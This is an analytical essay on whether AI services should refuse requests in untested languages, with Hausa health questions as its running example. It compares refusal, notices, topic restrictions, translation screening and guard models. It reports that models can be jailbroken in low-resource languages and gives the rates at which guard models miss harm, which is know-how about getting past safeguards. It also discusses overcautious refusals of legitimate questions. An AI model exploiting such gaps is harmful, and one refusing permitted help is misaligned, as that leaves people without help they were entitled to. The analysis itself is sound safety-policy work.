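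No researcher or institution seems to have published a proposal to refuse all requests in untested languages. Kanepajs and colleagues mention total refusal only as a perfectly safe but useless extreme. They instead recommend that regulators require developers to report results by language. Refusal by default is therefore best treated as a product design, and Google has come closest to using it.

### Bard and Chrome

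Google released Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in March 2023. It officially supported only English at first, and Google added Japanese and Korean in May, as it announced in *What's ahead for Bard*. When Slator, a news site for the translation industry, tested Bard for *Google Bard on Machine Translation*, it refused requests in unsupported languages with the message that it was "trained to respond in a subset of languages at this time".

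The refusals were inconsistent. Bard translated Korean into English but declined to translate Japanese into English, although Google supported both. Bard also told Slator that it could translate between 133 languages.

Bard stopped refusing most large languages on July 13, 2023, when Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) announced support for over 40 languages in *Bard's latest update*. Search Engine Roundtable listed 46, including Swahili but not Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic. It is unclear when the refusals ended for languages still off the list. In a later trial, Slator's *Google Bard Translation*, Bard offered to "try my best to help you" with these languages, so Google had probably relaxed the rule by then.

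Google seems to have used the list partly as a safety measure. In its update log, reproduced in *Bard is available in new places and languages*, Google said that the first three languages had taught it "how to launch languages responsibly". According to Gizmodo's *Google Bard Can Now Chat With You in Spanish, Arabic, and Chinese*, Bard's product director said that people had tried to get harmful answers from Bard in each proposed language. Bard is therefore close to the kind of case that Kanepajs and colleagues did not find in 2024, although Google's July announcement doesn't mention a rule for declining other languages.

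Google's Chrome browser includes a small model that websites can use. During an early preview, Google blocked the model's answers if they appeared to be in a language that Google had not tested. Pereira (2024), in *The model attempted to output text in an untested language*, complained that the error message in the title appeared for almost any content.

Google still limits which languages its Chrome AI tools accept, but developers can easily avoid the limit. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025, updated May 2026) lists five accepted languages (English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish) and warns that anything unsupported may produce an error. Ceylan (2025), in *expectedInputLanguages support in Proofreader API*, found that Chrome's proofreading tool rejected Dutch, Spanish and Turkish when the developer declared the language, but corrected all three properly when the developer declared nothing.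 A Chrome product manager replied that Google was not blocking undeclared languages, but that developers who relied on this had more responsibility to evaluate quality and safety themselves.

### Mistakes in identifying the language

A language identifier typically compares the letters and short letter sequences in a text with patterns it has learned for each language. A short message contains few sequences to compare, and a message in two languages matches patterns from both. Hindi written in Latin letters doesn't match the patterns for Hindi in Devanagari. A rare language is hard to identify because there is little text to learn its patterns from, and it may closely resemble a more widely used language.

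The mother might type only "paracetamol yaro 12kg nawa?", which means roughly "paracetamol, boy, 12 kg, how much?". Only "yaro" and "nawa" are Hausa, so a language identifier could easily mistake the message for English or another language that borrows the same drug name.

Google's products have made this kind of mistake with English. Pereira asked the Chrome model to rate the content of an English news page and return the scores as structured data, and Chrome blocked the answer as being in an untested language. Other developers in the Pereira discussion got the same error when they asked for a single word or a particular layout. A Google employee confirmed that a required format could cause the detector to misidentify the language, and pointed developers to a setting that avoids the problem on their own machines.

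Scientific names can cause the same problem. In *Unsupported language when certain names are present*, a developer posting as quesadillavirus describes using Gemini to sort thousands of fungi and bacteria. The calls failed on certain Latin names, such as *Penicillium aurantiogriseum*, with error code 6, which Google defines as an answer "flagged for using an unsupported language". Many drug names also look like Latin, so medical questions could be unusually prone to this error.

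Sometimes a service stops without saying why. In *When will additional languages be available in Gemini?*, a developer describes an app that worked in Spanish and English but failed in Galician, Basque and Catalan with the reason "UNKNOWN". Another user guessed that the three languages were not on Google's list of supported languages. If that is right, neither the developer nor the app's users could tell whether a language restriction or a technical fault had caused the failure.

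These are individual complaints, so they show what kinds of mistakes identifiers make but not how often. Even a low error rate can affect many people, because most messages to a large service are in tested languages. Suppose a service gets a million messages, 1% of them in untested languages. Its identifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The service then refuses 9,000 messages in untested languages and 9,900 in tested ones, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes.

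The developer can reduce these mistakes by refusing only when the identifier's confidence score is very high. But then short and mixed-language messages get through, and an attacker can write those deliberately. For doubtful messages, the service could ask the user to choose a language from a menu. That takes an honest user a few seconds, but an attacker can lie about which language they are using.

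### Who the ban stops

A ban on Hausa that applies to every answer would also block people who only partly rely on the model's Hausa. An English-speaking nurse may want to translate "take with food" into Hausa for a patient, a student may want to practise verbs, and a bilingual shopkeeper may switch languages mid-sentence.

An exception for translation would allow the nurse's request, but people could abuse it by asking the model to translate a harmful question and then answer it. A separate translation tool is safer because it can't answer questions. Chrome offers translation separately from its general model, so a developer could block Hausa in the chat assistant and still let people translate Hausa with a separate tool.

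A ban, like Meta's supported-language clause for Llama 4, can't control which requests a downloaded open-weight model answers. If a commercial service refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can switch to an open model, though that model may be less able to help with the crime.

### Whether the ban prevents much misuse

The best argument for refusing by default is that it stops people from jailbreaking the model in languages they don't speak. The developer can't test every language in depth before launch and may not know which ones have the weakest safeguards, but it can refuse requests in all untested languages at once. If few people use the assistant in a language, the developer may think it loses little by refusing.

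This argument assumes that a model's safeguards are much weaker in untested languages than in tested ones. That was true of GPT-4 in 2023 and is still true of many small models, but it is less true of recent large ones. GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in the ten African languages that Azime and colleagues studied as it was in English. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested failed most often in English, which a ban on untested languages would not affect.

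Kanepajs and colleagues also found mixed results in their own experiment. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the EU's 24 official languages to five large models from 2024. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted harmful requests more often in languages with less web text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B showed no significant tendency to do so. So even in 2024, the case for refusing requests in languages such as Maltese depended on the model.

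The same experiment shows that testing a language is often a better choice than banning it. The five models' 24,000 answers cost about $135 in fees, or a little over a dollar per language per model. At that price, a developer could run the same test on one model in 200 languages for about $225, then restrict only the languages with poor results. People would still have to check a sample. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 harmful requests that models had accepted in Latvian and found that translation had made two of them harmless.

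Developers can also strengthen a model's safeguards in languages where they are weak. Kanepajs and colleagues cite a study in which training on just 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the success rate of jailbreaks by more than half.

Refusing by default is easiest to defend as a short-term measure, for example in the first weeks after a developer releases a model with new biology abilities, and only in languages where the developer has not run even a machine-translated test. Refusing the mother's question is harder to defend. If a large model refuses her, she may turn to a small one on her phone, and the small models that Gabriel and colleagues tested in Hausa gave far worse health advice than the large one.

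### Options between serving and refusing

The options below protect different people, and each depends on something different working in Hausa.

| Option | Main protection | Main cost | What has to work in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible notice | Fewer speakers trust a wrong answer | People may ignore it | A short text written by a speaker |
| Refusing high-risk topics | No bad advice, and less misuse, on those topics | Good answers are lost too | Recognising the topic |
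| Translating before screening | Less misuse | Delay, expense and lost meaning | Machine translation |
| Reasoning in English | Fewer harmful requests slip past the model | Extra computing, weaker local knowledge | The model's own understanding |
| Multilingual guard model | Less misuse | False alarms | The guard model's Hausa |

### Notices

The easiest option is to add a notice. A mother asking in Hausa about medicine for her child might see this above the answer, written in Hausa: "Nobody has checked this assistant's medical answers in Hausa. Ask a pharmacist before giving medicine." She would still get the answer, but with a reason to doubt it. A notice would not stop someone who is trying to misuse the model.

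The wording and timing of a warning probably matter a lot. People learn to ignore a general warning under every reply, so it is better to show a specific one only when somebody asks about medicine, money or the law. A Hausa speaker should write it, because a model that can't be trusted to give the right dose in Hausa can't be trusted to word the warning correctly.

Most existing notices address developers rather than users. Microsoft tells customers that it trained and tested its content filters in eight languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish), that quality may vary in others, and that customers should do their own testing. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to state in their model cards where a language falls short of the safety threshold. That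 would help a company choosing a model, but not users like the mother in Sokoto, who won't read model cards.

### Refusing only high-risk topics

Under a topic restriction, the model helps people in Hausa with letters, homework and translation but declines requests on subjects where a mistake could do serious harm. The mother would get no dose, right or wrong, only a short message written in advance by a Hausa speaker, telling her to read the label and ask a pharmacist.

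This option depends on recognising the topic, which is usually easier than judging whether an answer is harmful. The word "paracetamol", for example, is almost enough to identify the topic. Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells to companies to place around a model, reflects this difference. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* has 16 more entries for denied topics (subjects the customer chooses to block) than for harmful content. The extra entries include Hausa, Amharic, Igbo, Zulu and Hindi in Latin letters. A clinic could therefore use the service to block Hausa questions about doses, even though Amazon doesn't offer its harm filter in that language.

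Not every company can do this. Microsoft says that its equivalent, which lets customers define their own categories, currently works well only in English.

The rule also has to cover the right range of requests. Restricting "medicine" would block even a question about what a pill is for. Restricting only "doses, and stopping or combining treatments" would block less, but those requests are harder to recognise. Political and religious subjects are riskier to restrict, because a model may mistake ordinary discussion for extremism. In an example Lucas and colleagues give from research on GPT-4, the model declined a student's question in Javanese about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia, but gave a substantive answer to the same question in English. A broad rule against "violence" would make such refusals routine.

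### Translating into English before screening

In this design, the service translates each request into English and runs an English filter on the translation. If the filter flags nothing, the model answers the original request, and the service can then translate and screen the answer in the same way. The developer can therefore use its best filter in every language the translator handles.

Translating Hausa requests into English before filtering them catches more harmful requests than filtering the Hausa directly only if the translator and the English filter are both accurate enough. Suppose the translator keeps the harmful meaning of 90% of harmful requests and the English filter catches 95% of those. Together they catch about 85% (0.90 × 0.95), so a direct Hausa filter is better only if it catches more than that. For a language with weak machine translation, the translator might keep the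 harmful meaning of only 60%, and then even a perfect English filter would miss 40% of harmful requests.

A translator can also hide harmful content by making text milder, as ChatGPT sometimes did in Mustafa and Wu's review. The developer can treat a refusal to translate as a sign that the request needs a closer look, but softened text looks like any other translation. A plain translation system with no safety training may therefore be the better choice.

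Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that translation catches obvious violations but object to relying on it. Translation adds delay and expense, and in some scripts the same text can take up to 5.6 times as many tokens. It also loses the cultural context that makes a phrase threatening or harmless, and gives attackers another component to exploit. They also object in principle to a service using English as the standard for judging every other language.

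How serious these objections are depends on the subject. Cultural context is often needed to recognize a slur, a political insult or a coded threat, and translation can lose it. That loss matters much less for a request for help making a nerve agent, which means the same thing in any language. Translation is therefore a reasonable way to screen for requests about weapons and cyberattacks, but a poor way to screen for hate speech.

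The filter does little for the mother, because her request is harmless and passes through. She then gets whatever the model writes in Hausa. Checking the answer would help her more. The service could translate it into English, extract the dose and the child's weight, and block the answer if the dose exceeds 15 milligrams per kilogram.

The developer could go further and have the model answer the English translation, then translate the answer back into Hausa. If the translation is good, this could considerably improve a small model's advice, because small models give much better health advice in English than in Hausa. But translation can also introduce dangerous errors. Changing "every six hours" to "six times a day", for example, would raise a safe dose to an unsafe one.

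### Reasoning in English

A developer can get some of the benefit of a separate translator by instructing the model to think in English before it answers. If a mother asks in Hausa about a dose of medicine, the model restates her question in English, works out the dose, and replies in Hausa. If somebody asks in Hausa for help with a crime, restating the request in English may trigger a refusal even if the original wording would not.

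This is easy to add because it takes only a line in the system prompt and some extra computing. But it depends on the model understanding the Hausa correctly, and nothing outside the model checks its restatement. It also doesn't address the failure Aziz and colleagues found, in which small models sometimes recognised a harmful request and answered it anyway. Because of the loss of local knowledge, the mother could also get advice about a brand of syrup that no shop in Sokoto sells.

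### Multilingual guard models

A guard model trained in many languages can screen the Hausa text directly. Among recent ones, PolyGuard is advertised as covering 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports these figures and notes that such models learn largely from machine translations of English safety data.

The same study tested both in eleven languages, using cases that native speakers had written or checked. Some cases were hateful statements without slurs or swearing. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a sentence quoting an insult to condemn it. The table gives the results for six of the languages, using the larger, 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

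| Language | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

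PolyGuard misses much less hate but flags more than half of the harmless cases in every language. To separate skill from strictness, the study also measured how well each guard ranked hateful cases above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Each guard averaged 0.81 across nine of the languages. Both scored only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, although PolyGuard's training included Arabic and Hindi. Individual native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on the same cases.

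A larger guard model doesn't necessarily fix this. Across nine languages, Qwen3Guard's small version averaged 0.65 and its large version averaged 0.81, but the two scored the same in Hindi. A developer that upgraded its guard based on average scores could therefore leave its worst-served users no better protected.

The test is harder than ordinary use because its harmless cases were deliberately confusing, so the guards would flag far fewer ordinary messages. It also tests them on hate speech, although both are meant to screen requests to a chatbot. But the test is too easy in another way, because none of its eleven languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. It therefore provides no accuracy figure for a language like Hausa.

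Few independent figures exist for low-resource languages, and those that do are discouraging. The study cites SEAHateCheck, a hate-speech test for Southeast Asia, in which accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. The older guard WildGuard detected almost nothing in Tamil. A developer should therefore treat "119 languages" as a list of languages worth testing, not as evidence that the guard works in them.

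Guards can be less accurate even in dialects of English. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 guards, including PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, on 50 English dialects. Accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and averaged 67.1% in the dialects. Training on examples in the dialects raised accuracy to 97.4% and almost removed the average gap, although the guards still missed more harm in six of the dialects. The same approach might work for Hausa, but it would require people to write training examples in Hausa.

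A developer needs enough test cases in each language to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones when it decides which languages a guard handles badly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulates a guard whose true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the measured error rates in the best and worst languages differ by about 9 points on average. Detecting one language that is 10 points worse than the rest takes about 200 cases per language.

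### Filters from cloud providers

Many companies rent their filters from a cloud provider instead of running a guard model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (June 2025) introduced a version that supports up to 60 languages. The list of languages for the harmful-content filters has since grown to 84 entries, some of which repeat a language in a second script. Amazon says it tuned and tested the filters for 17 entries and only tested them for the others. It gives no accuracy figures with the list. The "Classic" tier covers only English, French and Spanish.

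AWS warns that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." Its list of supported languages for harmful-content filtering omits Hausa and Yoruba, so a company that runs a Hausa chat service on Amazon's cloud should assume that the filter won't work, even when turned on. Microsoft says more mildly that quality may vary, which gives customers less reason to check, even though its list of tested languages is much shorter.

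None of these filters would help the mother much. A question about a child's fever is not hateful, violent or an attempt to attack the model, so a filter that works correctly would let it through. An inaccurate filter might also block the question by mistake.

### Combining the options

The filters reduce misuse but do little about wrong advice, so a developer will usually need more than one option. For misuse, it could run both the translated screen and a multilingual guard, and block anything either one flags. If the screen catches 85% of harmful requests and the guard catches 60%, together they would catch 94% (1 − 0.15 × 0.40), assuming their failures are independent. The actual figure would probably be lower, because both depend on the same scarce Hausa text. Running both could also block more harmless requests, almost 6% if each wrongly flags 3%.

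Those false alarms are easier to accept if the developer uses the combined screen only for weapons and serious cyberattacks. Few ordinary Hausa conversations come near these subjects, and a single successful misuse could do the most damage there. The developer gets much of the protection expected from a total ban without blocking the shopkeeper or the nurse.

For medical questions, the developer could start with a topic restriction and then replace the refusal with fixed answers, written by a Hausa-speaking pharmacist, about the ten or twenty medicines people ask about most. When the mother asks about paracetamol, the service would ask for the child's weight and the strength printed on the bottle, and an ordinary program would calculate the dose. The model would only have to recognise what she was asking, and a developer with two Hausa speakers can test that in an afternoon.

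## Weighing the harm of serving against the harm of withholding

Restricting a model in an untested language prevents some harmful answers and some useful ones. Safety tests measure only the harmful answers, so to judge whether a restriction is worthwhile, a developer also has to estimate how much the useful answers matter to the people who would lose them.

### What speakers stand to lose

In Rwanda, community health workers with limited training are often the first people a patient sees. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams et al., 2026) tested whether AI could advise them, using 5,609 clinical questions collected from 101 of these workers in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Five language models and local doctors and nurses answered the questions, and experts scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. In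 English, every model scored higher than the clinicians. In Kinyarwanda, four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still higher than the clinicians, while the fifth, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. A model's answer in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a US cent, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's answer and $5.43 for a doctor's.

These scores are for written answers, so they don't show that any patient got better. The experts seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. A health worker would also catch some mistakes that a parent with a phone would miss. But the doctors and nurses represented an advice service that doesn't exist, so for many health workers the alternative to the model may be no advice at all.

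People ask an assistant about far more than medicine. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, offered recipients in rural Rwanda a ChatGPT-based assistant on WhatsApp in a pilot described in *The robots work at night* (2026). In about six months, 832 people sent it more than 21,000 messages, voice notes and other inputs. The charity had expected questions about business and its own programme, but people also asked why a child coughed at night, how to handle conflict with a spouse and how to avoid being cheated when buying livestock. GiveDirectly hasn't yet tested whether the assistant makes anyone better off, and plans to expand it only if economic outcomes improve.

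Good evidence exists on how digital advice affects farmers, though not from a chatbot. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomised access to a digital advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access knew more about recommended practices and adopted more of them, and their yields rose modestly. So digital advice can help if it is correct, but a chatbot's advice may not be. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a planned trial of chatbot advice, which would give farmers in some of 600 Kenyan villages an AI adviser called Farmer.Chat and measure their yields and income. Usage figures are easier to find. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, a voice assistant run by India's government has handled over 8.2 million farmers' queries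 about benefit payments in local languages. That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many of the answers were correct.

Schoolwork may be the most common use. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified 686,722 conversations that regular users had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot in mid-2024. Schooling was the main use for most users in two thirds of countries, and its share was higher in poorer countries. But almost none of the conversations were in African languages, and people in Africa and Asia used English more than their countries' knowledge of English would predict. A ban on Hausa in 2024 would therefore have ended few conversations, but a ban today could end many more because models have improved.

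There is especially little evidence on mental health in local languages. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) reviewed 52 studies and found that chatbots could reduce anxiety and depression, but most of the systems used English and Western approaches to therapy. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot randomised trial with Afghan women, also ran in English and consisted of one hour-long session. None of these studies measures legal help. In Devex's *AI tools that actually do something*, the economist Dean Karlan said there is more excitement about such tools than evidence of their impact. A developer should therefore treat the benefits as likely, but be suspicious of any precise figure for them.

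### The fairness arguments and their replies

If a developer withholds a model in a language, its speakers lose this help, and those with the fewest alternatives lose the most. This argument is strong against refusing everything but weaker against a narrow restriction, such as blocking questions about doses while still answering those about homework and farming. It also depends on the answers being good. The small models in the Hausa health study gave such poor advice that Hausa speakers would lose very little if it were withheld.

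Lucas and colleagues compare the neglect of smaller languages in AI with colonial governments' suppression of local languages and knowledge. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) make the more practical argument that as companies and governments build language models into ordinary services, people whose languages the models don't cover will be left behind. The best reply is that unequal protection is also unfair. A 2024 essay in TIME describes social media companies' failure to moderate hate speech in Myanmar and Ethiopia, where people had access to the product without the protection that English speakers had. The history of exclusion is therefore a good reason to make models safe in a language quickly, but it doesn't settle whether to release them in that language in the meantime.

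Withholding a model in a language could also make it harder to improve the model in that language. Peppin and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which developers use models to write training data and to grade other models. Both uses work best in languages that models already handle well, so the gap between those languages and others widens. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) similarly warns that developers are refining their strongest models instead of widening access. Without users in a language, developers would have no conversations in it to learn from and no revenue from it to pay for improvements.

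There is some evidence that how well AI works in a language affects how many people use it. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) compared 147 countries and found that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower in countries with low-resource languages, after allowing for differences such as income and internet access. It attributed this gap to language. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes faster adoption in Asia partly to models' improvement in Asian languages.

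But a developer doesn't need to launch a product to collect data. Aya, an open research project described by Peppin and colleagues, gathered over 200,000 human-written or human-edited examples in 65 languages with the help of 3,000 collaborators. It relied heavily on volunteers, and its Burmese group stopped contributing when civil war broke out, but a company could pay people instead. Live conversations are also of limited use if none of the developer's staff can read them. Smaller languages may bring in too little revenue to pay for improvements even when the service is open. Kinyarwanda answers in the Rwandan study used about 30% more tokens than English ones, which raised their cost. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in an essay for the think tank CEPA that market forces are unlikely to close the gap.

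People who can't use one model may turn to another with weaker safeguards, which Lucas and colleagues raise as a downside of false refusals. Many people seem to use whatever is easiest to get. Capacity's *Microsoft report warns of DeepSeek's rise and a global AI divide* reports that use of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, is an estimated two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. In many places its popularity coincides with being the default on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. These findings don't show that DeepSeek is less safe in Hausa or that language refusals send people to it, but they make it unrealistic to assume that someone who gets a refusal will stop asking. A developer could reply that it is responsible only for its own answers. That may matter legally,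 but it doesn't help a patient who gets bad advice from another company's model.

The last argument for release is that adults may choose to use a flawed tool. GiveDirectly ran its pilot on the principle that people in poverty know best what they need, so it let the assistant discuss most subjects and instructed it to send dangerous questions to a call centre. This argument holds only if people know about the flaws. A warning in English doesn't help a Hausa speaker who can't read English, and a written warning may do little for people who rely on voice notes, as many of the charity's less literate users did. Even with a good explanation, consent can be doubtful. One commenter on *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* questioned how far recipients could consent to staff analysing their messages, given their level of education and the money on offer.

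An adult may accept the risk of bad advice, but can't accept the risk of fraud on a neighbour's behalf. The TIME essay points out that AI may help people run scams entirely in a language other than English. If a fraudster uses a model to write persuasive messages in Hausa, most of the victims will probably be Hausa speakers.

### The double disadvantage

In a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, Lucas and colleagues argue that speakers of low-resource languages often get both less help and less safety. They call this a "Dual Curse", in which models help with harmful requests more often in these languages and are less useful for ordinary ones. Some of the arguments above assume instead that speakers must choose between more help and more safety.

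The main figures come from tests of GPT-4 that predate the position paper, reported by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) in *The Language Barrier*. The researchers translated harmful requests by machine, translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 grade them, with no human check. They report that 35% of answers in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with 1% in high-resource ones, and that 80% were relevant to the request, compared with almost 100%. The position paper opens by describing such failures in GPT-5, but it cites this study of GPT-4.

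The study's results for individual languages show somewhat less harm but also fewer relevant answers. Across the nine low-resource languages it lists, the harmful rate averaged 30%, ranging from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and only 74% of answers were relevant. The harmful rate is the share of relevant answers that were harmful. In Hausa, 76% of answers were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so about 24% of all Hausa answers were harmful.

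The evidence on usefulness has a bigger problem, because Shen and colleagues sent GPT-4 only harmful requests. Their results can't show how often it refused or misunderstood harmless questions. The refusals of harmless Punjabi questions in IndicSafe are better evidence on usefulness, though they came from a small model. Among recent models, the double disadvantage is still obvious in small models but much less so in GPT-5.6 Luna. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their headline figures rest mainly on one source and need replication.

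Shen and colleagues trace models' weaker safety in low-resource languages to pretraining. During safety training, a reward model scores answers to teach the main model which ones to prefer. Their reward model for Llama 2 picked the better answer 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance. Lucas and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on safety training added afterwards and should build safety into pretraining.

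Their main example of a solution doesn't support this conclusion. In safety context distillation, a model learns from a teacher model's safe answers, and the technique cut harmful answers by 78–89%. But the original work, *Aya Model* (2024), added those answers after pretraining, as 3% of the fine-tuning mixture. People graded the results in English, Arabic and Hindi, none of which is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. The example suggests that safety training after pretraining can work well, at least in languages with a fair amount of text. Shen and colleagues did test extra multilingual pretraining, which lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both high- and low-resource languages, so the gap stayed the same.

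The paper's other proposals are more useful to a developer deciding about one language. Lucas and colleagues want the same rules everywhere for harms such as weapons instructions and child sexual abuse material, but want communities to define more local harms, such as caste slurs. They also want developers to publish how often attacks succeed in each language and how often the model refuses requests that the community considers legitimate. Refusing by default would score perfectly on the first measure and as badly as possible on the second, so it couldn't count as the safe choice.

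### A worked comparison

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 conversations a month in an untested language. Without restrictions, the model solves 5,000 problems and gives 50 harmful answers. With a restriction on high-risk topics, it solves 4,500 problems and gives 10 harmful answers. If it refuses every request, it solves no problems and gives no harmful answers.

To compare these options, somebody has to decide how bad a harmful answer is. If one harmful answer is as bad as *k* solved problems are good, the net benefit is the number of solved problems minus *k* times the number of harmful answers.

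| Option | Problems solved | Harmful answers | Net benefit, *k* = 5 | Net benefit, *k* = 50 | Net benefit, *k* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | 5,000 | 50 | 4,750 | 2,500 | −20,000 |
| Restricted service | 4,500 | 10 | 4,450 | 4,000 | −500 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from full to restricted service gives up 500 solved problems to prevent 40 harmful answers, or 12.5 solved problems per harmful answer. Moving from restricted service to refusal gives up another 4,500 to prevent the last 10, or 450 per harmful answer. So full service is best if *k* is below 12.5, restricted service is best if *k* is between 12.5 and 450, and refusal is best if *k* is above 450.

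Restriction does well over such a wide range because it removes 80% of the harm and only 10% of the benefit. If the model solved only 2,000 problems under a clumsier restriction and still gave 30 harmful answers, the restriction would remove 60% of the benefit and 40% of the harm. It would then never be the best option, because full service would be better below *k* = 100 and refusal would be better above it. A restriction is worth considering only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

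The right *k* depends on the problems and harms involved. Most people would give up far more than 13 homework answers to prevent one child's overdose, but perhaps not to prevent one clumsy stereotype. A developer should therefore weigh benefits and harms separately for each subject. It might find that full service is best for schoolwork and restriction is best for medicine, even if a single total favoured one policy for both.

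### What the sum leaves out

The totals don't show who is harmed. Fifty harmful answers count the same whether they reach people who can check them with a nurse or people who have no clinic nearby. They also count the same whether the person harmed is the user or somebody the user has cheated. A developer should at least not count helping a fraudster write a better message as a "solved problem", and should report harm to third parties separately.

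The figures for refusal hold only if people stop asking. Suppose instead that 40,000 of the conversations move to a less protected model that solves problems in 3% of them and gives harmful answers in 0.2%. Refusal would then lead to 1,200 solved problems and 80 harmful answers, which is worse than restricted service on both counts. Some people would also switch when the restricted service declined their question, so its figures would get worse too. A developer could ask a sample of speakers what they would use instead.

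Rare catastrophes are difficult to include in this comparison. Suppose full service adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a disaster whose harm equals the benefit of 10 million solved problems. That lowers its expected monthly benefit by 1,000 solved problems. If the restriction removes this risk, restriction becomes the better choice even at *k* = 5. But nobody can estimate such a chance from ordinary conversations, because almost every month would pass without a disaster. It makes more sense to set a separate limit on help with weapons and serious cyberattacks, and not to let any amount of homework help justify exceeding it.

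The ordinary harm rate is also uncertain. Suppose speakers review 1,000 random conversations and find no harmful answers. That would happen about 60% of the time if the true rate were 50 per 100,000, but the result is also consistent with a rate as high as 300. If the rate were 300 and restriction still removed 80% of harmful answers, restriction would be best from about *k* = 2 to *k* = 75. A developer who sets *k* at 50 should therefore restrict the service at either rate, but for one who sets it at 100, the choice between restriction and refusal depends on the true rate, which the review can't determine.

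Reviewing more conversations soon becomes expensive. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the researchers paid their own evaluators.

Solved problems are no easier to count, because people may be pleased with advice that is wrong. In a study of an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), every surveyed clinician who had the tool said it improved their care, which is encouraging but is still an opinion. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a better measure at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. On-site doctors who had treated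 the same patients themselves then assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and the researchers also compared the plans with laboratory tests. A developer could use a small version of this design to check its estimate of how many medical problems its model solves.

### Net benefit or equal minimum safety

The sum follows a net-benefit rule, which picks the option with the best balance of good over harm. The main alternative is to require the same minimum safety in every language, whatever the benefits. Suppose this minimum allows at most 20 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. Full service would fail with 50, and restricted service would pass with 10. At *k* = 10, the net-benefit rule would still pick full service, which has a net benefit of 4,500 against 4,400 for restricted service.

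A minimum has practical advantages. Outsiders can check a harm rate more easily than a claim about thousands of solved problems. A company that earns money from a language has a reason to choose a low *k*, and a fixed limit gives it less freedom to do so. The rule is also fairer in one respect, because Hausa speakers don't have to accept a danger that the company would consider unacceptable in English.

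However, the rule can leave people worse off for the sake of fairness. With a limit of 5 instead of 20, even the restricted service would have to close, and speakers would lose 4,500 solved problems a month to avoid 10 harmful answers. Small languages might also fail only for lack of evidence, because demonstrating a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers, which may be more than the available speakers can grade.

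Whether a model meets the minimum depends largely on what it is compared with. In the Rwandan study, models were slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but better than local clinicians. Requiring parity with English would withhold those answers, while requiring answers as good as a local clinician's would allow them. The second standard seems better for patients in Rwanda today, but it also permits lower standards wherever health care is poor, which an equal minimum is supposed to prevent.

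The most defensible policy probably uses both rules. A developer could set the same limit on severe harms in every language, covering harms such as help with weapons and dangerous errors about medicines, and restrict any subject where it can't meet that limit. It could decide everything else by net benefit, including letters, schoolwork and most farming questions. Where answers remain less reliable than in English, speakers should get a warning they can read or hear. Some severe harm would still occur, and some good medical answers would be lost, but an outsider could see why the developer had accepted each loss.

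### Who should decide

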